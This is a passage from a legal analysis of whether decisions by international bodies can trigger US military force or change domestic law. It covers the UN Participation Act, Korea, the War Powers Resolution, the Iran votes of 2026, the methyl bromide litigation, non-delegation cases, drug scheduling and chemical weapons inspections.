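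Senator Burton Wheeler tried to restore something close to Lodge's condition. His amendment would have required Congress to authorize the use of force in each case. Opponents answered that an invasion would happen before Congress could act, and Senator James Tunnell warned that having to go back to Congress every time would make the United Nations useless. The amendment lost 65 to 9. The Act then passed the Senate 65 to 7 and, after two hours of debate, the House 344 to 15.

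The congressional committees answered concerns about the power to declare war by reporting that enforcement action on the Council's order "would not be an act of war" but an effort to prevent one. When a Kentucky congressman asked whether there would be a war if the other side fought back, the bill's defender conceded that there would be if the fighting spread sufficiently, though "it would not be aggressive war". This was a rather weak basis for avoiding a constitutional question, but the committees did not need it for section 6 itself, because under that section Congress would already have voted on the force.

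No President ever sent Congress an agreement. The military staffs of the five permanent members began negotiating in 1946 but soon deadlocked. The Soviet Union wanted each member to supply equal land, sea and air forces, while the others would accept different kinds of forces of comparable overall strength. They also disagreed about where the troops should be based until needed. Section 6 is still law, but it has never governed a deployment.

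Congress did create a smaller standing authorization in 1949 that requires no separate agreement. If the United Nations asks for help in settling a dispute peacefully, the President may lend it up to 1,000 military personnel as observers, guards or other noncombatants, provided he finds this consistent with the national interest. According to Turner, the most the United States had supplied by then was 452, and the bill passed both houses by voice vote with no opposition. Legislators evidently accept an open trigger readily when the action is small and harmless.

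### Truman and Korea

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. The Security Council, which the Soviet delegate was boycotting, called for a withdrawal the same day and asked members to "render every assistance". Truman authorized air and naval support on the evening of 26 June and announced it on the 27th. The Nautilus Institute's *Ending the Korean Armistice Agreement* (1997) records that the Council adopted its second resolution, which recommended that members help repel the attack, a few hours after the announcement. Ground troops followed within days.

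No Article 43 agreement existed, so Truman could not use section 6, and he did not ask Congress for any other authorization. Tom Connally, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, recalled in his memoirs that Truman telephoned to ask whether he would need a declaration of war. Connally told him that a man may shoot at a burglar without going to the police station for permission, and warned that a long debate in Congress could tie his hands. Truman met congressional leaders on the 27th, and they supported him. A Republican senator who attended told the Senate the next day that nobody had asked the leaders for advice on the plan.

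The need for speed does not really explain why Truman did not ask Congress for authorization. The House cheered his announcement and voted 315 to 4 to extend the draft, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *President Harry Truman's 1950 Decision to Intervene in Korea* points out that Congress had declared war on Japan within hours of Roosevelt's request. Taft said there was "no legal authority" for what Truman had done, but added that he would vote for a resolution approving it.

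The State Department defended the intervention in Korea as an "international police action" and listed 85 earlier occasions when presidents had sent forces abroad without express authority from Congress, including to pursue pirates. None came near the scale of the Korean War, which involved more than 5.7 million American military personnel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Declare War Clause, Part 7* (2024). No court ever ruled on the State Department's theory.

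Lawyers still disagree about whether Truman acted lawfully in Korea. In *The Korean War* (1995), the leading case against Truman, the constitutional scholar Louis Fisher argued that the President had violated both the Constitution and the UN Participation Act. Fisher held that Congress must approve the use of force against another state in advance, and that the Charter created no duty to supply troops until an Article 43 agreement existed. Turner replied that senators had foreseen in 1945 that there might never be an agreement, and that one of them, Scott Lucas, had said the country would be "legally and morally bound" to furnish forces anyway. He also relied on Article 106 of the Charter, under which the permanent members consult on joint action until the agreements come into force, and on Article 51, which preserves the right of collective self-defence. In 1962 the International Court of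 Justice rejected the view that the Security Council is powerless in an emergency without Article 43 agreements.

Fisher overstates his point about the statute, because the limit at the end of section 6 withholds an authorization but does not forbid the President to act on some other authority. Truman still needed such an authority, though, and the ones Turner proposes are not strong. The President's duty to execute the laws includes treaties, but the Council had only recommended military help, and a government that declines a recommendation breaks no law. Article 51 and the 1962 opinion concern what states and the Council may do under international law, not which branch of the American government decides. The defeat of Wheeler's amendment is better evidence for Turner, but the senators who rejected it were considering a bill under which Congress would first approve a force of limited size.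 Turner himself accepts that nearly everyone expected this. Fisher's reading of what Congress agreed to in 1945 is more convincing, even though later presidents have followed Truman. *The Gloss of War*, a law review article on the legacy of Korea, traces how government lawyers came to cite the war as a precedent without regard to what historians know about it.

The Supreme Court did not let Truman extend his claim to the domestic economy. When he seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to keep a strike from disrupting the war effort, the Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no statutory or constitutional authority to do so.

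### The North Atlantic Treaty

The North Atlantic Treaty, signed four years after the Charter, avoids most of these difficulties because its members promise less. Under Article 5, each member chooses its own response to an attack on an ally, which need not include armed force. Article 11 leaves the domestic procedure to each member's "constitutional processes". No NATO body can order a member to fight. Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that an attack on an ally would not put the United States "automatically" at war. The Senate then approved the treaty but declined to write his interpretation into its resolution.

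The wording leaves open which constitutional process applies, because the branches disagreed about that before the treaty and still do. When NATO invoked Article 5 in September 2001, Congress passed its own authorization for the use of force two days later.

Such a promise was credible to allies partly because American soldiers were stationed where an attacker would have to fight them. When Truman planned to send 100,000 troops to Western Europe, he claimed power as commander in chief to send forces anywhere in the world, and senators objected. In 1951 they settled on a resolution that approved the transfer but called for congressional authorization to send more than four divisions. If war came, Congress would still have the formal power to decide whether to fight, but it would have little practical choice with American divisions already under attack.

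Congress has also tried to keep a President from abandoning the promise. A 2023 law, the first of its kind, bars withdrawal from the North Atlantic Treaty without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* notes that the law is in tension with a 2020 Justice Department opinion, which held that the President may leave treaties without congressional approval.

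### The War Powers Resolution on treaties

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973, over President Nixon's veto, to regain control after Vietnam. The President must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and must withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 if their safety requires it, unless Congress has authorized the operation. Under section 5(c), the two houses can order an earlier withdrawal by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the President for signature.

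Section 8(a)(2) of the War Powers Resolution bars inferring authority for hostilities from any treaty, whatever its date, unless Congress has passed implementing legislation that specifically authorizes the use of force and states that it is meant as authorization under the Resolution. This rules out the argument that joining the United Nations or NATO was itself consent to fight. Congress can still consent in advance. If a President ever brought it an Article 43 agreement, the resolution approving the agreement could contain the required statement.

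The executive branch can reply that Congress, in section 8(d)(1), disclaims any intention to alter the President's constitutional authority. According to Executive Functions' *Trump's Interpretation of the War Powers Resolution Is Wrong But Not Crazy*, Antonin Scalia used that clause in 1975 to approve the evacuation of Americans and some Vietnamese from South Vietnam. He then headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive on the law. By the same reasoning, section 8(a)(2) does not constrain a President who claims power under the Constitution, since that President is not inferring it from a treaty. The office went further in *Authorization for Use of Military Force Against Iraq Resolution* (2002), where it described as long-standing the position that the War Powers Resolution cannot restrict the President's constitutional authority to use force.

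Treaties can still serve as evidence of a national interest. When the United States bombed Libya in 2011, the office argued that a Security Council resolution enlarged the President's power because he had to protect the Council's credibility. *The Cost of “Empty Words”* (Glennon, 2011), a comment on the opinion, takes its title from the office's statement that the Council's edicts should not be "empty words". On the office's argument, a treaty body's decision cannot authorize the President to act but can enlarge an authority he already has. It is unclear what section 8(a)(2) would still prevent under that reading.

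Another weakness is that one legislature cannot bind the next. Under section 8(a)(1), spending bills do not authorize hostilities unless they do so specifically. In 2000 the Office of Legal Counsel nevertheless concluded that Congress had authorized the continued bombing of Serbia over Kosovo by funding it, because a later Congress could consent in any form it liked. Section 8(a)(2) is open to the same objection.

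### Formosa in 1955 and Iraq in 1991

Congress has sometimes given clear consent before a war. In January 1955, when Communist China threatened the islands held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, President Eisenhower asked Congress for authority to defend them. The Formosa Resolution allowed the President to use the armed forces "as he deems necessary" to protect Formosa (Taiwan) and the neighbouring Pescadores against armed attack, including related positions in friendly hands. The House approved it by 410 to 3 and the Senate by 85 to 3.

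The resolution defined the place and the danger, but let the President decide whether an attack had occurred and how to respond. No international body had a role. Two weeks later, the Senate approved a mutual defence treaty with Taiwan that referred to constitutional processes much as the North Atlantic Treaty does. That wording left open the question of domestic consent, which the resolution supplied. The resolution's weakness was that its authority lapsed only when the President reported that the area was secure. No President did, so it lasted until Congress repealed it in 1974. By then Congress had seen a similarly worded resolution become the legal basis for the Vietnam War. The Gulf of Tonkin Resolution of 1964 let the President take "all necessary steps" to help certain Southeast Asian states that asked for assistance.

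Congress's 1991 resolution on Iraq comes closer to letting an international body trigger the use of force. After Iraq occupied Kuwait, the Security Council adopted Resolution 678, which authorized member states to use "all necessary means" unless Iraq complied with the Council's demands by 15 January 1991. On 12 January Congress authorized the President to use force "pursuant to" that resolution, by 250 to 183 in the House and 52 to 47 in the Senate. Congress's resolution also contained the statement of authorization that the War Powers Resolution requires. Before using force, the President had to tell congressional leaders that he had used all appropriate peaceful means and that these had not worked and would not work. President George H. W. Bush made that determination, and the bombing began on 17 January, Baghdad time.

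Because Congress voted after the Security Council had decided, it knew the enemy, the purpose and the deadline, and it gave up much less than it would have under section 6. The margin in the Senate suggests that an open-ended promise to fight whenever the Council asked would have failed. But Congress defined the purpose through the Council's resolutions, so the purpose was as broad as they were. Resolution 678 allowed force to "restore international peace and security in the area" as well as to free Kuwait. In an October 2002 opinion, more than a decade after Kuwait was freed, the Justice Department treated the 1991 law as statutory authority for a new war against Iraq. By then Congress had passed a new authorization, and it did not repeal the two laws until December 2025.

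### Venezuela, Iran and the votes of 2025 and 2026

Recent presidents have claimed to need neither Congress nor the Security Council. On 3 January 2026 American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The Office of Legal Counsel had approved the operation in a memorandum dated 23 December, which the Justice Department published in redacted form ten days after the raid. According to JURIST's *US Justice Department discloses internal memorandum on capture of Maduro* (2026), the office considers whether an operation serves important national interests and how large it is likely to be. Pompilio's *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (2026) reports that the office found the operation would not amount to war in the constitutional sense. The office accepts that Congress must first approve any operation whose expected "nature,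 scope, and duration" amount to war. According to Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*, that is the only limit the office acknowledges.

The memorandum also holds that the President may act even when doing so is inconsistent with international law. Brookings' *Using military force in Iran* traces this position to a 1989 opinion, which treated the UN Charter as non-self-executing and therefore no limit on the President's own authority. Under the 1989 and Libya opinions together, a Security Council resolution can add to the President's power, even though the Charter that created the Council does not limit it.

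In 2025 the Senate rejected resolutions against hostilities with Iran, by 53 votes to 47 in June, and with Venezuela, by 51 to 49 in November. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The 60-day limit would have expired around the start of May, but on 1 May the White House wrote to Congress that a ceasefire on 7 April had ended the hostilities. Just Security disputes this because military operations continued. When strikes resumed in July, the administration argued that a new conflict had started a new 60-day period. The abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Poole on the War Powers Resolution and the Iran War* (2026) rejects that argument and notes that the limit has not forced any President to withdraw in more than five decades.

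On 23 June the Senate voted 50 to 48 for a concurrent resolution, which the House had already passed, directing the President to remove American forces from hostilities with Iran. It was the first time both houses had passed such a directive, according to Zengerle (2026), in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war*. The White House dismissed the resolution as having no force of law. That position has some support in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), where the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot take legally binding action without presenting it to the President for signature or veto.

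Under that ruling, if Congress authorized force in advance and reserved the right to recall troops by a simple resolution, as the Bundestag can, a President could ignore the recall unless two-thirds of each house overrode his veto. An expiry date in the original law is safer because it takes effect without another vote.

Later attempts on Iran did not get as far. In July the House passed a second resolution, but the Senate rejected a similar one (Newsday, *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran*, 2026). Another measure failed in the Senate in September, 50 to 49. On 19 November the Senate rejected another House resolution, 51 to 48, and Senator Tim Kaine complained during the debate that the President had not complied with the June directive (Project Euthyna, *Senate rejects measure to end U.S. military involvement in Iran war, 48-51*, 2026). Democrats won control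 of both houses in the November elections. Anderson calculates that they will still lack the votes to overcome a Senate filibuster or a veto, and expects them to wait for legislation that gives them some leverage over the President (*Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, 2026).

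## United States: rules changed by a treaty body

Treaty bodies change the rules for American companies far more often than they ask for American troops. Under many environmental, health and arms control treaties, the member states meet regularly to revise limits, lists and exemptions. Congress does not vote on these revisions, so if a company or an agency ignores one, a court may have to decide whether the revision is law in the United States. The leading case concerns a pesticide used on crops such as strawberries and tomatoes.

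### Methyl bromide and the Montreal Protocol

Farmers inject methyl bromide into the soil to kill pests before planting, but the gas damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 commits its members to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals on agreed timetables. The Senate approved it in 1988, and Congress wrote its terms into the Clean Air Act in 1990.

In 1997 the members agreed that developed countries would end production and consumption of methyl bromide by 2005. Some crops had no good substitute for it, and the members could not settle in advance what to allow for those crops, so under Article 2H they decide at their meetings how much each country may still produce or import for "critical uses".

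*Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), describes how the United States got its exemption for 2005. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited applications from users in May 2002, and in February 2003 the government asked for about 10,000 metric tons for sixteen uses. Two expert groups reviewed the request, but the treaty's members deadlocked in November and had to call an extraordinary meeting. In March 2004 they accepted 8,942 tons of critical uses, with 7,659 tons allowed from new production and imports and the rest to come from existing stocks.

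The members also decided that a country should permit new production only if stocks could not meet the need, and only after taking all technically and economically feasible steps to reduce use.

EPA's rule of December 2004 allowed the full 7,659 tons. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, asked the court to enforce the conditions. It complained that EPA had not subtracted existing stocks from the new production, had let non-critical users draw on those stocks, and had not checked whether 8,942 tons was the feasible minimum. EPA would not disclose the size of the national stockpile, but from the record it appeared to be at least as large as the whole allocation for 2005.

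NRDC also had to show that the rule harmed its members. Its expert expected the new production to cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 cases of nonfatal skin cancer. The judges first dismissed the case because the risk to each member seemed trivial. On rehearing, they accepted that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would probably develop cancer because of the rule, and then decided whether the conditions were law.

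### What the judges decided and what they only warned of

The Clean Air Act lets EPA exempt critical uses "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol". NRDC argued that this made the members' later decisions binding on the agency, because the Protocol provides for them. The D.C. Circuit held that the decisions were not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. EPA therefore won whether or not its rule broke the conditions in those decisions.

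The judges based this ruling on their interpretation of a statute and a treaty. They found nothing in the Protocol to suggest that later decisions would bind domestic courts. Courts may use a later agreement to interpret an ambiguous treaty term, but the Protocol had no terms on stocks or feasible minimums to interpret, so the decisions filled a gap in it. The judges called Article 2H an "agreement to agree", which courts do not usually enforce in contract law either. They also noted that the members met again after EPA's rule took effect and neither criticized the United States nor began the Protocol's non-compliance procedure.

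Judge Randolph, writing for the court, warned that if the decisions were law, Congress had either delegated lawmaking to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the President and the Senate. The court applied a canon of interpretation under which judges choose a plausible reading of a statute that avoids a serious constitutional question, so it did not hold that Congress lacks the power to do this. Judge Edwards, who concurred, stressed that the holding was narrow. He added that the court had not decided whether an international tribunal's rulings bind American courts when a treaty commits the country to obey them.

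To support its reading, the court imagined a fuel-saving treaty with France and Germany whose members later agree on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. Nobody would think that agreement changed American law. The example is a poor match for the case because it leaves out the statute, in which Congress told EPA to act consistently with the Protocol. The judges had mentioned this instruction as a reason an earlier precedent might not apply.

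The ruling also doesn't explain the legal force of the tonnage limit. The Protocol bans methyl bromide except as far as the members permit it, so EPA couldn't allow any new production without their decision. If the agency had allowed more than they permitted, say 20,000 tons, it would arguably have broken the Protocol's ban, which Congress had made law. Yet the court called the members' decisions unenforceable without distinguishing the permitted amount from the conditions attached to it. A later court could treat the amount as a fact that lifts the ban, and the conditions as a political promise.

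### Treaties that have to adapt

*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), an unsigned student note in the Harvard Law Review, sharply criticizes the ruling. It argues that the methyl bromide phase-out depended on delegation because the members could not have agreed on every exemption beforehand. It also argues that if American courts disregard later decisions, the United States will find it harder to join treaties that must respond to new facts, and its partners will have less reason to trust it to follow decisions it helped make.

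The case did less damage than that suggests. EPA remained free to follow the conditions, and the judges expressly said that the executive can still make and carry out such arrangements within the law. The environmental group lost the power to force the agency to comply. It lost again in January 2008, when the court denied its petition against the 2007 exemption, according to ELR's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2008). But a treaty partner worried about American compliance would value an American group's ability to sue, since the other members had shown little willingness to enforce the conditions themselves.

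Congress can also write the link into the statute. The Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include "adjustments", which are changes to the phase-out schedules that need no new ratification. Under the Protocol, a two-thirds majority can adopt an adjustment as a last resort, and it then binds every member, so the United States has no veto. If the members adopt a faster schedule, a separate section of the Act requires EPA to issue one too, but EPA must write it as a rule after taking public comments. Congress was more cautious with methyl bromide in 1998, when it told EPA to follow the Protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October that year and to be no stricter.

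The D.C. Circuit said that side agreements are not the law of the land "without congressional action". Whether Congress could have made them law depends on the non-delegation doctrine.

### Statutes that wait for a foreign event

Congress may not give away its legislative power, but it may give others discretion to carry out its laws. The Supreme Court set the modern test in *J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), which concerned a tariff law that required the President to adjust import duties to equalize production costs at home and abroad. The Court held that Congress may delegate power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives it.

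The conditions on methyl bromide look unremarkable under that test. "Technically and economically feasible" is a tighter standard than others the Court has accepted, such as a duty to regulate broadcasting in the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". If Congress had let EPA alone set exemptions under the same standard, it would hardly have raised constitutional concern. The D.C. Circuit's warning must therefore depend on who holds the power, and the intelligible-principle test is little help on that question.

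An older line of cases concerns contingent legislation, in which Congress writes the whole rule but makes its effect depend on a later event. In 1810, Congress provided that if either France or Britain stopped violating American neutral trade and the other did not follow within three months, earlier trade restrictions would revive against the one that refused. President Madison proclaimed that France had complied. Officials then seized British goods that the *Aurora* had brought to New Orleans. The owner argued that Congress had given the President's proclamation the force of law. In *The Brig Aurora* (1813), the Supreme Court saw no reason why Congress could not revive a statute conditionally.

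*Field v. Clark* (1892) extended the idea. Congress had made sugar, coffee and some other goods free of duty, but told the President to suspend the exemption for any country whose own duties on American products he considered unequal and unreasonable. That country's goods would then be subject to duties Congress had already set. The Court upheld the law on the ground that the President only declared the event on which Congress's will was to take effect. That description fits *The Brig Aurora* better than *Field*, where the President had to judge what was unreasonable.

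These cases allow a trigger that depends on what happens abroad. France's decision whether to change its policy helped determine what Americans could import, but the President made the finding, and Congress had written every restriction in advance. A statute that made a named chemical illegal once a treaty body listed it would resemble these cases fairly well, especially if the President had to certify the listing. The resemblance would be weaker if the statute let the treaty body choose the permitted tonnage, because Congress would not have written the whole rule.

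Congress has nevertheless passed statutes that incorporate rules other governments write later. On federal land such as military bases, federal law applies the criminal law of the surrounding state, including offences the state creates afterwards. The Supreme Court upheld this in *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958). The Lacey Act goes further and makes it a crime to import wildlife taken in violation of foreign law, so a foreign legislature can change what an American importer may lawfully do. Courts of appeals have rejected arguments that this delegates power to foreign governments. But an importer can avoid the foreign rule by not dealing in goods from that country, whereas a domestic manufacturer could not avoid a production limit set by a treaty body.

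### More latitude in foreign affairs

The government usually answers non-delegation objections in this area by citing *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936). Congress had let President Franklin Roosevelt ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if, after consulting other American republics, he found that a ban might help restore peace. A company accused of selling machine guns to Bolivia objected that Congress had delegated too much power. The Court upheld the law, reasoning that Congress must often give the President more freedom abroad than the Constitution would allow at home.

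Justice Sutherland, who wrote the opinion, based part of this on a theory that power over foreign affairs passed directly from the British Crown to the union rather than coming from the Constitution. Historians have attacked that account, partly because the states acted as sovereigns in some respects after independence. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court declined to adopt Sutherland's broadest statements about presidential power. His opinion's narrower holding, on how much Congress may delegate, is still good law.

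Congress can delegate broadly to the President in foreign affairs because the President already has constitutional powers there and answers to American voters. An international organization has no such powers and does not answer to those voters. *Curtiss-Wright* therefore supports a statute that lets the President act on a treaty body's decision, but offers much weaker support for a statute that gives the decision legal force by itself.

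### The doctrine after *Gundy* and *Consumers' Research*

For a time the Supreme Court seemed ready to tighten the test for all delegations. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), it considered a law that let the Attorney General decide whether sex offenders convicted before its passage had to register. Five of the eight participating Justices upheld the law, but one of them, Samuel Alito, was willing to reconsider the doctrine in another case. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for three dissenters, wanted to replace the prevailing use of the intelligible-principle test. He would still let Congress leave details to officials or make a rule depend on "executive fact-finding". Contingent legislation would therefore survive even this stricter doctrine, but the word "executive" might exclude findings by a foreign panel.

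The Supreme Court has not adopted the stricter doctrine. Its decision in *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications companies must pay into the fund at a rate that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adjusts every quarter. The challengers argued that the statute set no objective limit on the amount and let the agency redefine what the statute covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*. The Court upheld the statute by six votes to three. Congress had told the FCC to collect what was "sufficient" for defined services and beneficiaries, which the majority read as both a minimum and a maximum. The Court has struck down statutes on non-delegation grounds only twice, both times in 1935, according to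 a Harvard Law Review comment also titled *FCC v. Consumers’ Research*.

Two parts of the ruling matter for treaty bodies. The statute describes the subsidized service as an "evolving level" that the FCC must update as technology changes, and the Supreme Court accepted this because the agency still had to apply fixed criteria. Congress can therefore authorize rules that change as the facts change. The FCC also relies on a private company to project the fund's costs and revenues. The Court allowed this because the company only recommends figures, which the agency may revise. If the agency makes no further change within fourteen days, it is deemed to have approved the resulting rate.

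It follows fairly directly that the safest design is for the treaty body to recommend and an American agency to approve, change or reject. Congress might even let silence count as approval after a short period. But the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can give it instructions, while no single member has such control over an international body. And if the treaty obliges the United States to accept the body's decision, the agency's freedom to refuse exists only in domestic law.

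### The tariff ruling of February 2026

Congress must also make clear that it has delegated a power at all. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court considered the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The Act lets the President respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad after declaring a national emergency, and the powers it gives him include the power to "regulate" imports. President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs on goods from nearly every country. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%.

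The Court held, by six votes to three, that the Act does not authorize any tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the power to tax belongs to Congress and that the Act mentions neither tariffs nor duties. The government could not name another statute in which the power to regulate included the power to tax. No President had used the Act for tariffs in almost fifty years. When Congress did delegate tariff powers, it normally set limits, such as a maximum rate of 15% and a time limit of 150 days.

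The six agreed on the result but not on all the reasons. Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before the executive claims a power of vast economic and political significance. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough, so the Court as a whole did not apply the doctrine to an emergency statute.

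The government had asked for exceptions to the doctrine for emergencies and foreign affairs. Roberts rejected both in the part of his opinion that only three Justices joined in full. He warned that emergencies can become a pretext for taking power from Congress. Dozens of emergencies under the 1977 Act were still in force, the oldest from the Iranian hostage crisis. He rejected the foreign affairs exception more narrowly, noting that the President has no peacetime tariff power of his own and leaving open how the doctrine applies to other powers. The three dissenters, Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Alito, would never apply it to foreign affairs statutes, since Congress usually means to give the President flexibility there. The question remains open because three Justices took each side and the other three did not need to decide.

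Anyone drafting a statute with a foreign trigger should assume the stricter answer. A general power to "regulate" or take "necessary measures" after an international finding would be open to challenge if the government used it for something drastic. Congress can satisfy the doctrine by naming the action, its limits and the body whose decision triggers it. But a court could then no longer avoid the constitutional question by reading the statute narrowly, as the D.C. Circuit did.

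The Justices also disagreed about non-delegation, though the majority did not rule on it. Thomas argued that the doctrine protects only core legislative power, meaning the power to make rules that can deprive people of life, liberty or property. He regards importing as a privilege, so in his view Congress could freely delegate power over foreign trade. Gorsuch replied that the Constitution does not divide Congress's powers this way. He also doubted that foreign affairs justify a weaker test when the President's authority comes entirely from Congress. Under Thomas's theory, Congress could probably delegate the power to limit methyl bromide imports more freely than the power to limit domestic production, although the Protocol counts both toward one total.

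### *Medellín* and the decisions of international courts

The Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law, and American courts apply those that are self-executing. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court considered whether courts must also apply a decision made under a treaty.

José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. The police had not told him he could contact his consulate, as the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review his case and those of fifty other Mexicans, even if they had raised the point too late under state law. President George W. Bush then told state courts to comply.

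The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the Texas courts did not have to obey the ruling. Everyone accepted that the United States had an international duty to obey it. But in the UN Charter each member only "undertakes to comply" with such decisions, and the majority read this as a promise of future action by governments, not an instruction to judges. The President could not turn the duty into domestic law by himself, because that was Congress's job. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

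The majority left open the possibility that an international decision could have domestic force. It pointed to a statute that requires federal courts to enforce the financial awards of certain investment tribunals as if they were state court judgments. Through that statute, Congress consented in advance to decisions it had not seen, and the Court mentioned the arrangement with apparent approval. However, the methyl bromide decisions differ from investment awards because they set new rules for a whole industry rather than settling particular disputes under existing rules.

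### The dispute over international delegation

Legal scholars disagree about whether judges should be more suspicious when Congress gives power to an international body than when it gives the same power to a domestic agency. Most start from the control that the President and Congress have over agencies. The President appoints agency heads and can usually remove them, while Congress sets agencies' budgets and can rewrite their powers. In a 2009 article on *Medellín*, John McGinnis argued that delegation has drawbacks even at home and greater ones abroad, where these controls are weaker. Julian Ku added that international bodies lack democratic legitimacy and that Congress cannot give it to them through a constitutionally doubtful delegation.

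*International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* replies that an organization that values American membership must consider American preferences, and that some treaties give the United States a veto. The methyl bromide decisions needed consensus, so the President arguably had more control over them than over many independent agencies. This reply is persuasive for bodies that decide by consensus, but it does not answer the objection for bodies that can outvote the United States. The note accepts that an unconstrained power to amend a treaty without unanimity might fail even the ordinary test. Senator Taft's 1945 objection also applies, since the President would control the veto.

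In a 2004 article, Edward Swaine focused on the purposes of the separation of powers, one of which is to prevent too much power from gathering in one place. Delegating to an international body spreads power away from the national government, so by that measure it may be less dangerous than giving the President more power. The argument is stronger against the concern that the executive is too powerful than against a company's complaint that voters cannot remove the people who make the rules.

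McGinnis answers that voters would not know whom to blame, because Americans know more about what happens in Washington than in Geneva, so politicians can hide behind decisions made abroad. He and Ilya Somin cited a survey in which 58% of respondents knew that the Supreme Court determines whether laws are constitutional, but only 35% claimed to have heard of the International Criminal Court. The Harvard note suggests that people may simply know less about institutions that matter less to them. Voters also don't need to understand how a treaty's committees work to punish the politicians who joined it. Neither side has much evidence on this point.

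They also propose different remedies. Curtis Bradley argued in 2003 that courts should presume decisions of international bodies are not self-executing, leaving Congress to give them effect. McGinnis would accept international delegations only in treaties that two-thirds of the Senate approves. The Harvard note would apply the same lenient test to all delegations, and it warns that special requirements for clear wording could weaken American negotiators and derail harmless agreements.

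Bradley's presumption describes most accurately what the courts have done, and it has few drawbacks if Congress can overcome it with a clear statute. The note is right that no Supreme Court decision supports a general ban on international delegation. But its definition covers any power to create obligations with the force of American law, and the comparison with an ordinary agency becomes less convincing as American officials have less power to stop such obligations.

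### Drug scheduling under the Controlled Substances Act

Under American drug law, a decision by an international body can already trigger domestic action. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, can place a substance under international control on the advice of the World Health Organization. Under the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, it does so by simple majority, so the United States can be outvoted.

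The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 divides drugs into five schedules. Before adding a drug, the Attorney General normally needs a medical and scientific evaluation from the health department and must make findings on matters such as the drug's potential for abuse. But if treaties in force in October 1970 require control, the Attorney General must issue an order controlling the drug without making those findings or following the normal procedure. People who then make or sell the drug without permission can go to prison. Congress thus attached criminal consequences to votes that the treaty body had not yet taken when the Act passed.

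The Attorney General still chooses the schedule that best carries out the treaty duty. In 2018, for example, regulators approved Epidiolex, an epilepsy medicine made from cannabidiol, a compound in cannabis. Health officials concluded that it did not meet the criteria for control, but the Drug Enforcement Administration put it in schedule V, the least restrictive, because of the Single Convention.

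Congress protected domestic procedure more when it prepared to join a later treaty on psychotropic substances such as LSD and amphetamines. The health department publishes each proposed international listing, invites comments and makes a recommendation that binds the American delegate in the negotiations. If the Commission lists the drug anyway and the normal domestic process cannot finish in time, the Attorney General must issue a temporary order under schedule IV or V. Parliamentary committees in some countries similarly instruct ministers before international votes, but the American instruction comes from an executive department acting under a statute.

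The Supreme Court has not ruled on these treaty provisions. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), it unanimously upheld a purely domestic power to schedule drugs temporarily, but left open whether Congress must give more specific guidance when criminal penalties follow. The treaty provisions would probably survive, because Congress specified the field, the possible consequences and the treaties, and an American official issues every order. An opponent could object that the official has no real choice about whether to control the drug, so the Commission decides whether Americans commit a crime.

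### International inspectors in American factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 raises a different problem, because foreign officials from the treaty's organization inspect factories to check that they are not making chemical weapons. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site at short notice, and the organization's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours.

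In 1998 John Yoo argued that the treaty violated the Appointments Clause. That clause requires the President, a court or the head of a department to appoint officers of the United States, and the Senate must confirm the most important ones. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court applied it to anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law. Yoo said the inspectors would exercise such authority even though no American official had appointed them and the President could not remove them.

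The Office of Legal Counsel took a different view in 1996, advising that the clause does not apply if Congress gives authority to people outside the federal government. Taken to its limit, that view would let Congress avoid the clause by giving power to people abroad. But Yoo's argument would also cover many foreign officials whom nobody considers American officers. Much depends on what the inspectors can do, since a person who looks at equipment and writes a report has less authority than one who can close a factory.

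Congress reduced the difficulty when it passed the implementing law in 1998. If the owner of an American plant refuses to admit the inspectors, the government must get a warrant from a judge, and for a challenge inspection it must show probable cause, as in a criminal search. Federal employees accompany the inspectors. The President may also refuse an inspection that could threaten national security. The Convention contains no such exception, so a refusal on this ground would very probably break the treaty even though it is lawful under American law.

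## Germany: capital calls by the euro bailout fund

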